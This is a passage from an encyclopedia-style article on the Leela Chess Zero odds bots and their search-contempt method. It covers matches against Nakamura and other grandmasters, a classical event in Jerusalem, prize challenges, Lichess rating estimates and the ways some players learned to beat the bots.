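Here $V$ is the engine's own estimate of its score, and $V_{opp}$ is the estimate it attributes to the opponent. If the opponent thinks taking the bishop is best, the trap is worth the full 0.85, with no allowance for a wrong guess about the opponent. Iida's group discussed that risk the following year. In 2001 Jeroen Donkers, Jos Uiterwijk and Jaap van den Herik published a probabilistic version, in which the engine considers several types of opponent and weights each type's reply by that type's probability. Search-contempt produces a similar mixture, but nobody has to write down the opponent's evaluation function, because the opponent is the same network, stopped early.

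A closer relative appears in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), in which Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent for KataGo, the open-source Go engine. The attacker's search used PUCT on its own turns and drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it could not have beaten a competent amateur. Unlike the odds bots, it could practise on an exact copy of its opponent. Joshi's paper cites this work only for its bearing on the robustness of self-play engines, and credits discussions with the Leela developers for the idea of search-contempt.

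Wang and colleagues also described a version that takes more computation, in which the attacker runs KataGo's full search at each position where KataGo is to move. lucario6607 suggested something similar to fix the self-refuting search. Whenever it was Black's turn in the tree, the human-like network would run its own small search without access to what the main search had found. The obstacle is the amount of computation. If half of a 20,000-node search consists of the opponent's positions and each needs a separate 40-node search, the engine has to evaluate some 400,000 extra positions per move, less whatever the small searches can share. The team's graphics cards evaluated 20,000 positions in about a second.

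## Matches and challenges against strong players, 2025 and 2026

The knight-odds bot still used the standard search when it beat the grandmasters Lenderman and Liang and lost narrowly to Benjamin. From late February 2025 the bots combined an odds network with search-contempt. The table lists their main results against identified players since then.

| Opponent | Date | Leela gives | Human's clock | Games | Score (Leela first) |
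|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikaru Nakamura | by April 2025 | queen | bullet | 5 | 2½–2½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | knight | 3'+2" | 16 | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | end of June 2025 | rook | 3'+2" | 14 | 9½–4½ |
| Grandmasters in the world's top fifty | February to December 2025 | rook | mostly 3'+2" | 59 | 44½–14½ |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | November 2025 | rook | 90'+30" | 31 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | queen for knight | 3'+1" | 34 | 14–20 |
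| Felix Xie | March 2026 | queen for knight | 3'+1" | 57 | 32–25 |

### Nakamura's three matches

Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, scored 50 per cent in five bullet games at queen odds. In the thread started by Restrepo, Kaufman compared him with a strong Lichess bullet player who was scoring 20 per cent against the same bot. Nakamura's bullet rating was about 160 points higher, which by the Elo formula raises the expected score from 20 per cent to nearly 40. He also had White in three of the five games, so his result is believable, though five games are too few to prove much.

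The knight-odds match was much more one-sided. According to Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. Leela played White without its g1 knight in every game. Nakamura had meant to play only three games, but after losing the second and third he kept going in search of another win. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) remarked that two points out of 16 would be an achievement against a top engine even without the extra knight.

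A 14–2 score corresponds to a gap of 338 points under the Elo formula. Kaufman had suggested that the two would be about even at 10'+5". A forum member doubted that anybody gains 338 points from a clock roughly three times as long, and Kaufman agreed that the gain was nearer 200. He thought the score exaggerated the difference, because Nakamura cared only about winning a second game and resigned some positions that he might have drawn. A score of 13–3 would reduce the gap to 255, which would still leave Nakamura a slight underdog at the slower speed.

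He had also prepared no openings and talked to his viewers throughout. But other elite players had done worse. Grandmasters from the world's top fifty had scored 4 per cent in 80 games against the same version, without a win. David Paravyan, another strong grandmaster, played well over 100 blitz games before winning one, and later won a few more out of hundreds.

Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports that Leela won seven games, drew five and lost two, even though Nakamura had White in eight of the 14. The bot had moved to a faster graphics card since May, which Kaufman thought helped modestly. Nakamura said he was "on tilt", playing badly out of frustration, but both his wins came near the end.

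Leela's lead in the rook match corresponds to 130 points. If the first move is worth 100 to 160 points at odds, the lead would have been about 190 to 220 had Leela played White throughout. Going from knight to rook odds therefore lowered Leela's lead by 120 to 150 points, close to the 110 that the difficulty scale of Leela Chess Zero implies. The agreement is probably luck, because the margin of error over so few games is more than 200 points. The gap between knight and rook odds is wider in larger samples. Leela's 96 per cent against top-fifty grandmasters at knight odds puts it about 550 points above them, and its 75 per cent at rook odds only about 195 points above. But different people played in the two samples, and the bots changed in between.

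### Jerusalem, at a classical time control

On 29 November 2025, 19 players at the Jerusalem Club played Leela on Lichess at 90'+30". Uri Blass organised the event and paid for part of it. Most players followed their games on real boards and entered a move online only when they were sure. Prize money for wins and draws gave them a reason to play seriously, and cheating would have been difficult because they all sat in one place. The Leela Chess Zero project reports one significant slip, at rook odds, when a player entered a wrong move just as he was about to force a repetition. The organisers scored that game as a draw. Leela moved at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running on one graphics card.

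In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents' FIDE ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463, the rating of the international master Yannay Ben Ari. Leela's performance rating was 2321, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2220 to 2460 by the usual calculation. That rating may be too low, because 12 of the 17 players at this handicap were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players' ratings tend to lag behind their strength.

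Leela performed at 2417 against the nine titled players, and the project's figures imply about 2210 for the other 14 games. The project attributes the gap to the early repetitions the bot allows, which weaker players accept while stronger ones play on. The draws in Jerusalem don't fit this explanation, because the titled players drew five of their 17 games and the others drew three of their 14. Underrated juniors in the weaker group may also explain the gap, but the samples are too small to choose between the two explanations.

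The project also looked at the accuracy scores that Lichess calculates with Stockfish. Nobody won with a score below 97 per cent, while some players lost with 90 to 92 and others drew with as much as 94. The project overstates what these scores mean when it concludes that beating the bot from a rook up requires near-perfection. Lichess derives accuracy from how much each move changes the winning chances, and a player with an extra rook can make many small slips without changing them much. The winner of such a game will therefore usually have a high score, even if their moves were not exceptional.

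The five human wins came from simplifying into a winning endgame. The 18 losses mostly came from complicated tactics that master-level players can usually see given enough time. Typically, Leela gradually reduced the deficit, one serious human error made the game close, and smaller human errors then decided it.

Winners from the first round moved up to knight odds, where Leela won both games, one of them against Ben Ari. The project says this confirms its belief that a fair opponent at knight odds and classical speed would be rated about 2600. One game can't confirm that, and Benjamin, rated 2473, had beaten the earlier version. Leela also played five games at two-knight odds, winning one, losing one and drawing three (one because of a computer crash). Its performance rating in those games was 1743, but three of them were against children of 12 or 13, and the project's guess for established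 adults is closer to 2000.

### The prize for beating queen-for-knight odds

Prizes are harder to offer online. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, Kaufman (2026) argues for blitz on the grounds that undetectable cheating becomes easier as games get longer and that titled players rarely accept long games for modest prizes. When he offered $300 in March 2026 to draw attention to LeelaQueenForKnight, he therefore restricted the challenge to titled players with known identities and online ratings above 2500. The prize would go to the first person to make a plus score in 30 consecutive games within 16 hours, with Leela playing White.

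The games were at first played at 3'+0" or one of two equivalent speeds. Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters. Kacper Drozdowski, an elite online blitz player, had the best result against it at this speed, with eight points out of 30. Kaufman then allowed 3'+1", and strong players played more than 400 further games. According to Leela Chess Zero, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. In a 70-move game, the extra second raises the average thinking time per move from 2.6 seconds to 3.6.

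The grandmasters Hovhannes Gabuzyan and Keith Arkell still did not win the prize at the slower speed, but Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was above 2700, won it with a total score of 20–14. Felix Xie, an international master, came closest among the others, with 25–32. Two more international masters scored around 30 per cent or slightly more.

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected in the forum thread that people make too many blind errors in blitz for the results to prove anything, and asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman answered that a strong grandmaster at 3'+1" plays about as well as a 2200-rated player at 30'+10", so a long-game rating would be several hundred points lower. Jerusalem supports that for rook odds, with an estimated difference of about 600 points between 3'+2" and 90'+30". The conversion is untested for queen-for-knight odds.

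A second challenge, in which LeelaPieceOdds gave two knights, opened on 21 March 2026. The prize was again $300, for the first player to achieve an overall plus score with at least ten wins. Drozdowski had just beaten the bot convincingly in test games at 3'+1", so Kaufman set the speed at 3'+0" and expected only someone on par with the very best grandmasters to succeed. The challenge was announced the day before play began, and it is unclear whether anyone has since won the prize.

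### One million public games

By the morning of 6 December 2025 the five bots had played 1,002,197 games on Lichess. LeelaQueenOdds had played 697,911 of them, LeelaPieceOdds 105,663, LeelaRookOdds 95,501, LeelaKnightOdds 89,137 and LeelaQueenForKnight 13,985. The best single estimate from the public games still comes from the survey of March and April 2025, which gave LeelaQueenOdds a break-even Lichess blitz rating of 2767 with White and 2607 with Black at 3'+2".

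Such ratings depend on the pool of players used to calculate them. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the bot's results at 3'+1" gave a performance rating of 2582 on the FIDE blitz scale, 2614 on the FIDE classical scale, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com. The highest and lowest figures differ by more than 450 points, although the games and opponents were largely the same.

A loss on time also counts the same as a checkmate. Restrepo describes one-minute games against LeelaQueenOdds in which he knew how to win but lacked the time, so he settled for a draw. Kaufman, who was 78, wrote in the thread about the million games that he generally lost to the queen-odds bot in blitz and won in rapid. A rating from fast games therefore depends on both how well and how quickly a person can convert an advantage.

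The bots also kept changing, so a break-even rating measured over several months is an average over several versions. LeelaQueenOdds received new networks in the summer of 2025 and again in December. The bots moved to a faster graphics card, and by December the search was using more nodes once a position was no longer objectively lost. In April 2025, before the faster card arrived, Kaufman wrote that sharing the hardware had been more of a problem a couple of weeks earlier, when demand was 6,000 to 7,000 games a day.

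People choose whether to play the bots in public games, and most of the strongest play only a handful. The challenges and the Jerusalem event avoid some of these problems because the players were known and had a reason to try. But they also attracted people who wanted to play a bot, and each of these samples is small compared with the public total. The public games are good evidence that the bots got much stronger, but weak evidence for any exact rating.

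### How the bots win

A person with an extra queen or rook wants to trade pieces, and much of Leela's play at these handicaps prevents that. A Lichess user called ArnieChipmunk, who holds the Candidate Master title, describes the experience in *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*. ArnieChipmunk and several clubmates, most of them rated 2200 FIDE or higher, lost their first three games to LeelaQueenOdds at bullet and blitz. One opening that the bot played as Black was 1.e4 Nc6 2.d4 f6 3.d5 Nd8, which gives this position with White to move (capital letters are White's pieces):

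```
8   r . b n k b n r
7   p p p p p . p p
6   . . . . . p . .
5   . . . P . . . .
4   . . . . P . . .
3   . . . . . . . .
2   P P P . . P P P
1   R N B Q K B N R

    a b c d e f g h
```

Black's knight has gone to d8, where the queen normally stands. The more natural 3...Ne5 would have let White offer a trade of knights with 4.Nf3, and 3...Nb4 4.a3 Na6 would have let White's bishop take the knight. On d8 the knight is out of reach, and it can later go to f7, which the f-pawn has vacated. That pawn also guards e5, where a white pawn would cramp Black. Moving it opened a diagonal to the king, but 4.Qh5+ only loses time for White after 4...g6.

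By ordinary standards Black has wasted three moves. White leads 39 to 30 in material, has two pawns in the centre and is about to develop freely. A strong engine would punish this, but Black is lost against a strong engine anyway, so the lost time matters little. Against a person, the position has advantages for Black, because no piece on either side can capture anything and White's extra queen needs open lines to be useful. White has to open those lines in a position that hardly anyone has studied.

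*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows other structures of this kind, with joke names such as "the mouse-slip English" and "the drunken Benko Gambit". One is a form of the Hippopotamus, in which Black moves a row of pawns one square forward and develops the pieces behind them. Kaufman says Leela has to rely on defences like this when it gives odds as Black, because it needs to avoid exchanges. As White it has several playable first moves, which is one reason he prefers the odds giver to have White.

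The knight-odds bot plays more normally. ArnieChipmunk met mainstream lines of the Sicilian and the French Defence, but found that knowing the theory did not help much. One would expect this style from the bot's training. A side missing only a knight needs a much stronger opponent for an even game, so the network learned against opponents who punish bad moves more often, and its best play against them is closer to good chess.

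Later in the game Leela often aims for closed positions. In the queen-for-knight challenge, players struggled to make progress without giving material back, and many then failed to win endgames in which they were only about a piece ahead. Nakamura made similar remarks during his knight-odds match, where he wanted to avoid closed positions but couldn't. In the thread Kaufman began, the forum member with about 1,400 games against LeelaQueenOdds mentions two other dangers, pawn storms and stalemate. A pawn storm against the king can be dangerous even without a queen behind it. He used to fall for stalemate tricks in completely winning endgames and says he has learned to watch for them.

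Kaufman says people lose partly through tactical blunders and partly because the bot gradually outplays them, and the balance varies from game to game. At full queen odds there is usually a fairly obvious blunder.

### Players who learned to beat the bots

A strategy that exploits an opponent's habits can itself be exploited, as in the Lichess post's example of rock-paper-scissors. Minimax play avoids this risk because it never counts on a mistake. At piece odds, though, minimax play guarantees only a loss, so the odds giver risks little by becoming exploitable. In practice, the risk depends on whether people can find the weaknesses and how much they gain from them.

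Restrepo, who posts on TalkChess as Father, found a way to draw that doesn't require great strength. He had already drawn with the knight-odds bot in 2024 by blocking the position. On 2 July 2025, just after Nakamura's rook-odds match, he drew three games with LeelaRookOdds at 3'+2" while rated 2082. Each time he put his pawns on c3, d4, e3 and f4. Two of the games lasted 85 and 125 moves, and for most of them he moved his king back and forth between g1 and h1 while Leela shuffled its pieces behind the locked pawns. A 182-move bullet draw with LeelaQueenOdds, which he posted in April, had the same structure. He may have lost other games he didn't post, but a 2082-rated player would normally expect to lose nearly every such game.

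ArnieChipmunk beat LeelaRookOdds after almost 100 attempts and then needed about 150 games to beat LeelaKnightOdds with White. The second win came after ArnieChipmunk noticed that when Leela developed its king's bishop on the long diagonal and castled early, it often let White start an attack by advancing the h-pawn quickly. ArnieChipmunk began resigning on the second or third move whenever the game took a different course.

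With Black the same approach took hundreds more games. ArnieChipmunk had written a book on the Center Game (1.e4 e5 2.d4 exd4 3.Qxd4), which Leela often chose at knight odds, and found a line leading to a particular endgame that Black was still winning after giving back the extra piece for a pawn. Leela kept following the same plan, which was not the best defence according to Stockfish, and ArnieChipmunk improved by a move or so each time until it worked. In total, ArnieChipmunk played almost 1,000 games and scored barely 1 per cent, including the many games resigned in the first few moves.

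*Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, by the same player, describes a win against Leela, which played without its b1 knight. Black chose the Philidor Countergambit, 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.d4 f5, which theory regards as bad for Black. Leela played the sharpest reply, 4.dxe5, and after 4...fxe4 5.Ng5 d5 6.e6 Black played 6...Bc5, a rook sacrifice devised by Paul Morphy, the strongest player of the 1850s. It lets White's knight attack the queen and rook at once from f7. White's other knight would normally come to c3 and attack Black's centre pawns, but Leela did not have that knight. ArnieChipmunk had written an article on this opening in 2020 but still lost the first few attempts.

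The two wins show slightly different weaknesses. The endgame win may have had little to do with Leela's unusual aim, since any engine that repeats itself can lose to someone who rehearses a winning endgame. A better defence would only have delayed the loss. The gambit win fits the rock-paper-scissors argument better. Entering a sharp line is a good bet against a typical strong player, who will probably go wrong in it. But the network has no information about this opponent's years of studying the line, so its estimate of his likely replies is badly off. Leela's variety in the opening is a partial defence, because it forced ArnieChipmunk to wait through many games for the right one. He needed hundreds of games for a single win, a tiny gain next to that of the program that practised on an exact copy of KataGo.

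Xiong's strength alone could explain his victory in the queen-for-knight challenge. He scored 59 per cent, below the 66 per cent that the Elo formula predicts for a 2700-rated player against an opponent performing at 2582. His losing record on the first day may suggest that he learned during the challenge, but he played only 34 games and the rules required 30 in a row, so if his winning run met that condition, at most four games fell outside it. However, other players rated above the bot's performance failed to score 50 per cent, and Xiong said that many one-minute games against the queen-odds bots had helped him. Experience probably mattered, but most of it came before the challenge.

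Longer practice seems to bring small gains. Restrepo copied the queen-odds leaderboard into the Nakamura thread on 7 May and again on 20 May 2025. All seven players who had at least 1,000 games on the first date had raised their ratings by the second, by between 3 and 95 points. Restrepo's own gain was among the smallest, at 11 points after 1,480 more games.
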